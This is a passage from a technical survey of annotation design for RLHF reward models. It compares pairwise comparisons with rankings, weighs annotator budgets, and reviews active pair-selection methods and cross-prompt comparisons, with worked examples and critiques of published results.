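None of these timing and ranking studies used chatbot responses, so a developer who wants to know how noise grows with $K$ has to run a pilot. In the simplest design, the developer picks a pair of responses in advance. Some annotators see the pair alone, others see it in a set of four, and others in a set of nine. The developer checks how often two annotators in the same group agree on the order of that pair. This check does not depend on whether the noise is normal or double-exponential.

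Poor memory should lower agreement on pairs anywhere in a large set. If annotators are careless only about the lower places, agreement should fall mainly on pairs of weak responses, and annotators may leave those responses close to the random order in which they first appeared. Tiredness should lower agreement late in the session, even on pairs shown alone. To see these patterns, the developer has to mix set sizes throughout the session and record each set's starting order and the time of every judgment.

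Suppose annotators agree on 73% of pairs shown alone and on 65% of the same pairs shown within sets of nine. If they are equally accurate and err independently, they are right 84% of the time on pairs shown alone and 77% of the time within sets of nine. Under the logistic model, assuming one typical gap between responses, the noise is then 1.34 times as large in sets of nine as in single comparisons. A nine-way ranking would be worth about 6.9 single comparisons instead of 12.3.

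## More responses per prompt or more prompts

A developer with a fixed number of annotator hours has to choose between having annotators judge more responses per prompt and having them cover more prompts. Adding responses to the same prompt saves reading time, because the annotator reads the prompt only once. But a reward model has to score responses to prompts that no annotator has seen, and even a careful ranking of nine answers to a question about tax returns reveals little about what makes a good poem.

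In the linear reward models that Zhu and colleagues analysed, the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, so a comparison gives information about the weights only where the features of the two responses differ. Nine responses to one prompt have 36 pairwise feature differences, but all 36 are combinations of the eight differences between the first response and each of the others. Comparisons on 36 separate prompts can give 36 linearly independent differences.

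Their bound on the error of a model with $d$ features, which holds with probability $1-\delta$, has the same form for pairs and for rankings:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts sampled, each with its own set of responses. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound. The number of responses per prompt can affect only the constant $C$ and the scale on which the bound measures error.

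### What three developers chose

Ziegler and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses, but how much reading this saved depends on the task. In their style tasks, the prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and each response added 24. With a 48-token excerpt, an annotator reads 144 tokens to choose from four responses and 96 to choose from two. The best-of-four choice therefore takes 1.5 times as much reading, and it gives as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons, so the information per token is the same.

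Showing annotators four responses instead of two is more useful when prompts are long. With a 1,000-word article and 100-word summaries, an annotator reads 1,400 words to choose from four summaries and 1,200 to compare two. Choosing from four yields 29% more information per word than a pairwise comparison, and ranking all four would yield 3.3 times as much as the comparison.

The style tasks didn't need many prompts either. Human judges preferred a model trained on 20,000 choices to one trained on 5,000 only 52% of the time for positive sentiment and 53% for vivid description, so quadrupling the number of prompts had little effect. A general assistant has to handle far more varied requests than these narrow tasks involve, so new prompts should help it more.

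Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, to collect comparisons faster. Their 33,000 training prompts would give 198,000 pairs if every ranking had four responses and 1.2 million if every ranking had nine. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

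They blamed the overfitting on repeated responses. Each response in a nine-way ranking appears in eight pairs, so after shuffling, the same text can contribute to eight separate updates of the model. Their reward models tended to overfit after one pass through the data, and shuffling the pairs amounted to several passes. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt in one update. The model then read each response only once, so a nine-way ranking took nine passes through the network instead of 36, and the model's accuracy on held-out data improved greatly.

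Processing the pairs together removes the repeated updates, but the dataset still covers only 33,000 prompts. The new loss also averages over the pairs from each prompt, so a nine-way ranking has the same total weight as a four-way one. That seems too little weight if a nine-way ranking carries 3.2 times as much information, but it could be close to right if much of the extra information is redundant.

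Meta chose pairwise comparisons for Llama 2, mainly to get more diverse prompts (*Llama 2*, 2023). Annotators wrote each prompt themselves and then chose between two responses, and Meta collected 1.4 million of these comparisons. Because writing a prompt takes time, cost alone would favour getting more than one comparison from each, so Meta must have valued new prompts highly. However, it didn't test pairs against rankings, and it left other formats to future work.

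### A worked budget

The following budget is an illustration with invented times. An annotator spends 60 seconds reading the prompt, 150 seconds reading each response and 15 seconds placing each response after the first. A ranking of $K$ responses then takes

$$T = 60 + 150K + 15(K-1) \text{ seconds.}$$

A comparison takes 375 seconds, a four-way ranking 705 and a nine-way ranking 1,530. In an hour, the annotator can make 9.6 comparisons, 5.1 four-way rankings or 2.4 nine-way rankings. If noise is constant and the responses are nearly equal, an hour of each yields about 10, 20 and 29 equivalent comparisons respectively, so nine-way rankings appear to yield about three times as much information per hour as pairs.

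This count treats every equivalent comparison as equally useful, whether or not it comes from a new prompt. To allow for overlap, let $m$ be the number of equivalent comparisons per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors as evidence about other prompts. If each has an error variance of 1, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

instead of $1/m$. The $m$ comparisons are therefore worth only

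$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

comparisons on separate prompts. Survey researchers use the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

For a four-way ranking, $m$ is 3.83. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the ranking is worth $3.83/(1 + 2.83 \times 0.3) = 2.07$ comparisons on separate prompts. At 5.1 rankings an hour, that is 10.6 comparisons an hour. The table repeats this calculation for rankings of other sizes.

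| Responses ranked | Seconds per ranking | Equivalent comparisons per ranking | Per hour, no overlap | Per hour, $\rho = 0.1$ | Per hour, $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 540 | 2.3 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 705 | 3.8 | 19.6 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 870 | 5.4 | 22.5 | 15.6 | 9.6 |
| 9 | 1,530 | 12.3 | 29.0 | 13.6 | 6.6 |

The best ranking size is about five when $\rho$ is 0.1 and about three when it is 0.3. With these times, a nine-way ranking yields more than pairs only if $\rho$ is below 0.18, and a four-way ranking only if it is below 0.37. If noise also grows with the size of the ranking, the best size is even smaller.

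The discount does not count the same correlation twice. The 3.8 allows for errors shared by the six pairs from one ranking, but it measures precision about those four responses only. A developer could know exactly how good those four are and still not know how to score a response to another prompt. The overlap probably arises because an annotator who misunderstands the prompt may misjudge every response to it, and because responses to one prompt often differ in the same few respects, such as length or whether they get a particular fact right.

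One prompt is never worth more than $1/\rho$ comparisons on separate prompts, however many responses the annotator ranks. The limit is 10 when $\rho$ is 0.1 and 3.3 when it is 0.3. InstructGPT's loss gives a nine-way ranking and a four-way ranking equal weight. When $\rho$ is 0.3, the first is worth 2.8 comparisons and the second 2.1, so equal weighting is a much smaller error than it would be without overlap.

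Rankings can yield more than pairs when the prompt takes a long time to read. In the earlier example of 40-word summaries, an annotator needs 150 seconds to read the article, 10 seconds to read each summary and 10 seconds to place each one after the first. Pairs yield 20 comparisons an hour, while five-way rankings yield 35 and nine-way rankings 32, even with $\rho$ at 0.3.

### Measuring the overlap

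The recommended size thus depends on $\rho$, which a developer has to measure. One way is to train a reward model on 1,000 four-way rankings, and then train others on growing numbers of pairwise comparisons, each with its own prompt. Suppose it takes 2,400 comparisons to match the accuracy of the first model. Each ranking was then worth 2.4 comparisons, and solving the formula for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho = \frac{3.83/2.4 - 1}{2.83} = 0.21$$

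With the times in the worked budget, four-way rankings would then yield 28% more per hour than pairs.

The developer must test all the models on new prompts. A test on further responses to the training prompts would hide the overlap, because a model that had learned only what makes a good answer to those prompts would do well. This method would also count any extra noise in four-way rankings as overlap, since noise makes the rankings less useful too. That does not matter for choosing a format, because the developer wants to know the value of a ranking whatever the cause, but the estimate may not apply to rankings of nine or to other kinds of prompt.

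### Tests on training data

When a label costs the same whichever prompt it belongs to, any positive overlap favours more prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in mathematics in *Does RLHF Scale?*, where they trained reward models to recognise correct solutions, drawing on 11,000 questions. One series used every question and varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from one-eighth of the set.

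Hou and colleagues compared reward models trained on equal numbers of labelled solutions and consistently got better results with more questions and fewer solutions per question. A set of 55,000 labelled solutions, for example, could contain five solutions to every question or 40 solutions to one-eighth of the questions. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of several new solutions to problems from a separate test set. The advantage of more questions was larger when the model picked from 64 solutions than from four. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly as they added questions.

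Their result supports Meta's reasoning, but it doesn't settle the choice for human annotators. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which one a person preferred. The experiment also held the number of labels constant instead of the annotation hours, so it didn't count the time saved by reading a question once for several solutions. Since its smallest setting was five solutions per question, it didn't test whether two responses are better than three or four.

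A newer experiment used preferences but varied only the number of prompts. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a much larger one. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and between 2 and 1,000 prompts, for a total of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then had each small model pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and measured how much higher the larger model scored the picks than an average response.

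The gain was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in comparisons adds less than the one before, so going from 6,000 to 60,000 adds 13% less than going from 600 to 6,000. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 34% of the labels.

Because the numbers of prompts and comparisons increased together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The formula for overlap suggests that the prompts contributed most. Even if $\rho$ were only 0.1, 300 comparisons on one prompt would provide less information than ten on separate prompts. A developer paying people for labels would therefore be unwise to copy the design, which suits labels that cost almost nothing.

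### A fixed budget for test sets

Developers also need preference data to test reward models, and the balance may be different there. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, simulated a fixed annotation budget for such test sets. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn stood in for true human preference, and the other nine were treated as imperfect copies of it. They checked how well a copy's accuracy on a test set predicted the results of optimising a language model with that copy.

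Without a fixed total number of responses, going from two responses per prompt to five raised the correlation between accuracy and results from 0.64 to 0.66 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and from 0.64 to 0.67 when the language model was trained by reinforcement learning. These gains are small, given that the two-response figures varied by 0.04 to 0.05. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses constant, more responses per prompt were still generally better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

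Simulated annotators sorted each set of responses through noisy pairwise comparisons, and each comparison used one unit of the annotation budget. More responses per prompt still helped when the reward model picked the best response, but at small budgets the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. More responses had no significant benefit with reinforcement learning.

The simulation probably understates what rankings offer per hour, because counting comparisons leaves out the time an annotator saves by reading the prompt and each response only once. But the gain in test sets is weak support for larger rankings in training, because training data has to help a model generalize to prompts outside the data, while a test set only has to show which reward model is better. For that purpose, a few varied responses to a prompt can reveal differences between models that one pair would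 miss.

### Datasets since 2025

Recent datasets with human labels tend to have few responses per prompt. The MultiPref data that Kaufmann and colleagues used in 2025 has 10,461 responses to 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. The annotation effort went into repeated labels rather than more responses, with four annotations for each comparison.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a team of fewer than 20 annotators who labelled pairs for about nine months. At 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, they would have labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in all. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

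The project's results also suggest that adding more prompts doesn't make up for unreliable labels. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, but 290,000 pairs selected with guidance from the human labels were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

Rankings of three are also still used. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), annotators ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public datasets that already had two responses per prompt, and the researchers added a third from a strong language model. In the worked budget, three is the best ranking size when $\rho$ is 0.3, and going from two responses to three adds 44% to the time but 133% to the equivalent comparisons before any discount.

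*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends generating four to eight responses to each of 50,000 to 100,000 prompts and having three people judge each pair. It aims for 100,000 to 500,000 pairs, or several per prompt. The handbook offers no data for these numbers. If different annotators judge the pairs from one prompt, each has to read the prompt and the comparisons still overlap, so this arrangement makes sense mainly when good prompts are hard to find.

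Developers can use more responses per prompt when a reward model judges them. *C2* (2026) generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and ran a tournament among them to build 20,000 training pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), pairing the best and worst of five responses worked better than pairing the better and worse of two. One language model's win rate, corrected for length, rose from 31.9% to 45.2%, while another's rose only from 15.1% to 16.0%.

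The language models were trained directly on these pairs, without a new reward model, so part of the gain probably came from having a better response to imitate. The comparison also didn't hold annotation cost constant, because a person would have to read all five responses to find the best and the worst.

Extra responses are also less useful if they are alike. In *DCRM* (2025), going from five responses per prompt to eight raised a similar win rate from 22.4% to 23.4%. *DCRM* describes this as diminishing returns and suggests that sampling every response from one model may have limited their variety. For Llama 2, Meta drew the two responses in each pair from different versions of its model and varied the randomness of the sampling. A developer who wants longer rankings could do the same, since annotators take as long to read a near-copy as a usefully different response.

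## Choosing which items to compare

Comparing two responses wastes an annotator's time if they are nearly identical or if one is obviously better. A developer who pairs responses at random pays for many such comparisons. Active selection instead uses the answers so far to choose the next items to judge.

Agreement between annotators shows how much effort goes into obvious pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison that the first response wins with probability $p$ has Fisher information $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 1/4 for a tie. Two annotators who judge the pair independently agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$. If they agree on a share $a$ of random pairs, the average random pair therefore has

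$$\frac{(1-a)/2}{1/4} = 2(1-a)$$

times the information of a near-tie. The labellers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project agreed 72% of the time, which gives 0.56. A developer who showed them only near-ties would need 44% fewer comparisons for the same precision, and no other way of matching responses by quality could save more. With 60% agreement, the most that matching can save is 20%, because most random pairs are already close calls.

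Other pairs waste effort by repeating what the developer already knows. Once a reward model has learned from 5,000 comparisons how much people like short answers, another comparison of a short answer with a long one adds little information, even if the vote is close. The ceiling of 44% doesn't cover this waste, which can be much larger.

### Rules for choosing pairs

The oldest rule is sorting, which compares each new item with the one in the middle of the sorted list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. If every answer were right, sorting 100 items would take about 525 comparisons, instead of the 4,950 needed to compare every pair. But one wrong answer early on can put an item in the wrong half of the list, and the procedure never rechecks that answer.

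Swiss pairing, which comes from chess tournaments, is more forgiving:

1. Pair the items at random and collect one comparison for each pair.
2. Update every item's score.
3. Pair each item with another that has a similar score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

An item that loses by bad luck meets weaker opponents in the next rounds and can climb back.

Both rules look only for close contests. Expected information gain also takes into account how uncertain the developer is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) defines it as the mutual information between the answer and the parameters of the reward model. The steps are:

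1. Keep a set of reward models that all fit the answers so far.
2. For each candidate pair, have every model predict the probability $p$ that the first response wins.
3. Calculate the entropy of the average prediction, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions.
4. Ask about the pair with the largest result.

Suppose two reward models both predict a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the first item in a pair. The annotator's answer can't show which model is right, so the information gain is zero. If one model predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits. It is hard to get a varied set of models when each one is a large neural network. *Subspace Inference* proposes a method for sampling them with little compute.

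D-optimal design avoids the need for many models. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which is true of the last layer of most reward models. If $x$ is the difference between two responses' features, the Fisher information about the weights is a matrix,

$$I = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(1-p)\,x x^\top$$

and the developer chooses the pairs that most increase its determinant. The determinant grows as the region of plausible weights shrinks, so the rule favours questions about whatever the data so far leave most uncertain. In practice:

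1. Train a reward model on the answers so far.
2. Compute $x$ and the predicted $p$ for every candidate pair.
3. Choose the batch of pairs that adds most to the determinant, counting the earlier data.
4. Collect the answers and retrain.

Finding the best batch exactly is too slow when there are many candidate pairs. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start with all the candidates in the batch, measure how sensitive the determinant is to each one, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so the batch can include two near-identical pairs.

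A developer can also choose who answers. Liu, Shi and Sun describe designs that pick the question and the annotator together, using a reliability parameter for each person. Fisher information near a tie grows with the square of this parameter, and in the task with rotated bars that Xing reanalysed, it varied 36-fold between participants. Sending more work to reliable people could therefore gain more than pairing closely matched items. But an annotator whose tastes differ from the majority's looks unreliable in such a model, and most of these designs assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject.

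### A worked case

Suppose a reward model scores responses by accuracy and level of detail, with current weights of 1 and 0.5. Earlier comparisons provide information of 40 about the first weight and 10 about the second, so the determinant of the information matrix is 400. The developer has the budget for one more comparison and has five candidates. The last column converts the growth of the determinant into bits, assuming that uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution.

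| First response compared with the second | Difference in accuracy, detail | Chance that it wins | New determinant | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more accurate | 1, 0 | 73% | 402.0 | 0.004 |
| Slightly more detailed | 0, 1 | 62% | 409.4 | 0.017 |
| Far more accurate | 4, 0 | 98% | 402.8 | 0.005 |
| More accurate but less detailed | 1, −2 | 50% | 442.5 | 0.073 |
| Near-copies | 0.1, −0.2 | 50% | 400.4 | 0.001 |

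Comparing a randomly chosen pair yields 0.020 bits of information on average. D-optimal design selects the comparison between the accurate response and the detailed one, which yields 0.073 bits, or 3.7 times as much. This comparison gives information about how much detail people would give up for accuracy, which the earlier data left unclear.

A rule that selects only for predictions near 50% can't distinguish this pair from the near-copies, which are almost useless. A rule that selects for the largest predicted gap picks the far more accurate response and gains only 0.005 bits. The best pair here is an exact tie, but a pair with a moderate gap can be better than a tie if its features differ more. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend moderate gaps and varied features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead bases its method on near-ties, arguing that these pairs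 are the most ambiguous and so the most informative.

### Information per unit of cost

The same calculation can choose between formats. Zhao and colleagues, who timed the rankings of hotels, divided the expected information from each question by its cost:

$$\text{best question} = \arg\max_h \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{after } h}] - G_{\text{now}}}{w(h)}$$

Here $h$ is a question to one person, $w(h)$ is its cost and $G$ is a measure of information, such as the determinant. Their algorithm works as follows:

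1. Fit a Plackett-Luce model to the answers so far.
2. For each question, calculate $G$ after every possible answer, and average these values by the probability of the answers.
3. Subtract the current $G$ and divide by the cost.
4. Ask the question with the highest ratio, and deduct its cost from the budget.
5. Repeat until no affordable question is left.

The test of the algorithm used simulated people who judged ten items with three attributes each. The algorithm could ask for a pairwise comparison, a choice of the best of ten or a ranking of all ten. It started with 50 random comparisons and had a budget of $0.90, with costs based on the times and pay in the hotel study. Its aim was to use answers from 20 people to predict which item a group of five others would choose.

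With the determinant as the measure, the algorithm selected a full ranking almost every time. This is because, based on the hotel timings and assuming constant noise, a full ranking of ten hotels yields nearly three times as much information per second as pairwise comparisons, while a best-of-ten choice yields less than pairwise comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed their own measure, minimum pairwise certainty. For each pair of items, it divides the estimated gap by its standard error, and the algorithm tries to raise the lowest of these ratios. The algorithm chose more rankings than pairs early on and a more even mix later, and it rarely chose questions about the best of ten items. Reaching the same accuracy cost 20% less than with random questions under one voting rule and 23.5% less under another, and the determinant did about as well.

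The random questions varied in format as well as in items, so part of this saving must come from asking for more rankings. The simulation doesn't show how much a developer would save by choosing items well within a single format. The algorithm is also greedy, meaning it looks only one question ahead. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a method can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans several questions ahead.

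### Simulated items and real people

The largest claimed saving comes from Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. They simulated 100 items with normally distributed qualities and measured the correlation between true and estimated qualities. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, keeps the rounds of a Swiss tournament but pairs items by the largest $p(1-p)$, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. Despite its name, the method doesn't compute how much one would learn from the answer.

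Swiss InfoGain was compared with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to random pairs and with Borda-Copeland, which compares every pair and counts wins. Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. To do clearly better, Borda-Copeland needed more than 15,000 and the random-pair model more than 17,500, so Swiss InfoGain used 83% and 86% fewer comparisons, respectively.

These figures are doubtful. In another experiment in the same work, Swiss InfoGain exceeded Borda-Copeland's correlation of about 0.96 after only about 550 comparisons, or 11 per item. With the simulation's noise, even 11 perfectly matched comparisons per item could give a correlation of at most about 0.94. The published pseudocode also compares every pair in every round, although the text describes discarding uninformative pairs. Even the count of 2,500 is hard to explain by pairing alone, since perfectly matched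 pairs in this simulation provide only about twice as much information as random ones.

*Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) replayed real votes from two collections in which people had compared all versions of each image or video, as if each sampling method had chosen the pairs. With 10% of the judgments in a full design for 15 people, the active methods' results mostly had correlations above 0.9 with the results from all the votes. For an image with 16 versions, that is 180 comparisons instead of 1,800.

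This 90% reduction is relative to comparing every pair, but random selection also needs far fewer comparisons than that. Three methods based on information gain did better than random selection. Swiss pairing ordered the items about as well as random selection or somewhat better, a much smaller advantage than Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report. Replaying stored votes also can't show whether people would slow down or tire when a method gives them mostly hard pairs.

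Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested algorithm-chosen and random questions on the same people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked 193 workers to compare policies for allocating intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. They described the 25 policies by features such as the number of life-years saved and survival rates by age. Each worker answered ten questions that an algorithm chose based on earlier answers and ten random ones, with either set first. The researchers then recommended one policy based on each set of answers and asked which the worker preferred.

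Of the 155 workers who had a preference, 94 preferred the recommendation based on the questions the algorithm selected, and 61 preferred the one based on random questions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.01$). The algorithm was designed to find a good policy for one person, not to estimate the quality of every policy. Wasting one of ten questions also matters more than wasting one of 100,000 comparisons used to train a reward model. Johnston and colleagues recorded how long each question took but used the times only to remove careless workers, so the result shows the benefit per question, not per hour.

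### Results for reward models and language models

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets, with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design on the last layer, with or without counting earlier data, gave the best and most stable results. The other rules included picking predictions near 50%, picking the largest predicted gaps, and maximising the variety of features without regard to $p$. The worked case suggests that D-optimal design did better than these three because it uses both the features and the predicted answer, while each of them uses only one.

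Earlier attempts with sets of reward models were less successful. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models for tasks in simulated environments and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving tried a similar method with language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) and found it no better than random selection. Their reward models all started from the same pretrained language model, so they tended to make the same mistakes, and disagreement between them was only weakly related to error.

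*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active with random selection in online DPO, a method in which a language model keeps writing new responses, a judge compares them, and the model learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and with GPT-5-mini as the judge it did worse on the same number of labels. Each cycle also took about 20.2 times as long.

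Oh and colleagues think random pairs did well because the responses came from the model in training, so any pair was relevant to it. But they tested only one selection rule, which kept the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then took the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. In the worked case, the pair with the largest gap was a poor choice. The experiment is therefore evidence against that rule more than against D-optimal design. The extra computing time would matter less with human annotators, whose time usually costs more than the computer's.

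Active selection made some training runs more stable. When one small model was trained to be harmless, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs because the model collapsed in some runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is more favourable. It describes a system that generates responses from many language models and selects which pairs to label. It recommends two selection rules for small budgets, DRTS and DeltaUCB, and warns that a rule that finds the best response may not find the most informative pair. It leaves human labelling to future work.

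This evidence doesn't support a fixed percentage for how much active selection saves. The savings depend on the selection rule, and most of the tests on language models used other models as annotators, which, unlike people, don't get tired or slow down on difficult pairs.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Developers normally show annotators two responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley-Terry loss works just as well if each response comes with its own prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that such cross-prompt comparisons give better labels. Two responses that one model writes to one prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators frequently pick the worse one. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average. By their calculation, a tenfold increase in the variance of these quality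 gaps raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84%.

Two responses to different prompts can be more informative to compare than a near-tie between responses to the same prompt, even when the answer is easier to predict, because they differ in many more features. Responses to the same prompt may be nearly tied because they are near-copies, like the last pair in the worked case. Comparing across prompts also gives a developer many more pairs to choose from. With two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, there are 1,000 pairs within prompts and nearly two million pairs overall.

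Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, using responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts gave better results overall than comparing responses to the same prompt. The advantage was greatest when the researchers chose two responses of middling quality for each prompt, in which case same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model. When they used the best and worst of ten responses, the advantage mostly disappeared. The average quality gap in random pairs was close to that in the middling pairs, which suggests that same-prompt comparisons often have this problem in practice. Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt comparisons made active selection more efficient.

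In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a large reward model supplied the labels. It gives every response a number, so it can compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax returns. A person may not know how to compare these, or may simply pick the response to the more interesting question. Some of the information would also be useless, because a reward model that picks among responses to one prompt doesn't have to rank them against responses to another.

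Cross-prompt comparisons also take longer, because the annotator has to read two prompts. In the earlier reading-time examples, a comparison goes from 180 to 330 seconds for summaries of long articles, but only from 430 to 440 seconds for long technical answers. Cross-prompt comparisons are therefore most promising for short prompts with long responses, provided that people can make them at all. A quicker way to avoid similar responses is to keep one prompt and draw the two responses from different models, as Meta did for Llama 2.

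### Harder pairs and inflated reliability

Near-ties take longer to judge. In the drift-diffusion model, a choice between equal options takes about twice as long as one between options that are two units apart. How much this adds to the total time depends on how much of that time is spent reading. If near-ties take twice as long to decide as random pairs, a comparison of two images goes from 5 seconds to 8, or 60% more. A comparison of two technical answers goes from 430 seconds to 450, or 5% more. At 72% agreement, near-ties carry at most 1.8 times as much information as random pairs. For the images, the extra time would cancel most of this gain.

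Mohammadi and Ascenso describe a selection method that weighs the information in a pair against the effort its ambiguity requires. If seeing only close calls makes annotators 25% less attentive, the information per label falls by 44%, which cancels the whole gain from matching at 72% agreement.

Selection can also make results look more reliable than they are. Schools and exam boards sometimes have examiners compare pairs of essays that a computer has matched for similar estimated quality. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Tom Bramley (2015) used simulations to show that this matching inflates the usual reliability statistic, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that isn't error.

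For example, suppose eight identical essays play a three-round Swiss tournament in which a coin decides every comparison. One essay wins all three rounds. Its opponents finish with 1.5 wins each on average, because its second and third opponents had also been winning. Under random pairing, the opponents of an essay with three wins would average only 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives more credit for beating successful opponents, so it places the lucky essay higher than it would under random pairing, and the unlucky one lower. This spreads out the estimates, and the statistic counts the extra spread as real differences in quality.

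Developers can guard against this by setting aside some random pairs that they don't use for selection or training, and testing the model's accuracy on those. Its accuracy on the selected pairs will look low if the selection rule favoured close calls.

Active selection also involves waiting, because it needs the earlier answers to choose the next question. With random pairs, a developer can prepare them all in advance and send them to a hundred annotators at once. Choosing questions in batches reduces the waiting. Johnston and colleagues removed it by calculating the next question for every possible sequence of answers beforehand. With three possible answers per question, that took about 29,500 calculations for ten questions, so the method only works for short sessions.

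### Whether selection favours pairs or rankings

Choosing items of similar quality helps pairs slightly more than rankings. In the earlier example with qualities of 2, 1 and 0, replacing the responses with three nearly equal ones would raise the information in an average pair by about 50% and in a ranking by 39%. In the simulations by Hajek and colleagues, the error with pairs was six times the error with very large sets when qualities varied widely, but only four times when all items were equal. Choosing similar items could therefore remove part of the disadvantage of pairs, but not most of it.

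Choosing which items to compare improves rankings less than pairwise comparisons, because annotators already do some of the selection as they rank. An annotator ordering four responses can see that one is clearly bad and spend the time on the other three. A developer who collects pairs has to use software to make this selection between rounds of annotation.

Developers can also choose which sets of items annotators rank. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) choose whole lists of items whose features together maximise a determinant, a method that Shen and colleagues adapted to pairs. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2024) uses D-optimal design to choose $K$ items from a larger pool. The search is much harder than for pairs, since 100 items form 4,950 pairs but 3.9 million sets of four, and the paper therefore uses an approximate method. Four close but different responses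 are also harder to find than two.

The simulation by Zhao and colleagues favored full rankings, but this result doesn't carry over directly to reward models. All its questions were about the same ten items, so ranking them never took effort away from a new prompt. In a reward model, the responses to one prompt often differ in the same few features, and D-optimal design assigns less value to measuring those features again. It can also spread single comparisons over the prompts where they add the most information, while a ranking has to stay with one prompt. Selection should therefore narrow the gap between pairs and rankings more for reward models than for hotels, and it could make pairs the better choice where responses to the same prompt overlap heavily. No experiment has yet compared selected pairs with selected rankings for an equal number of annotator hours.
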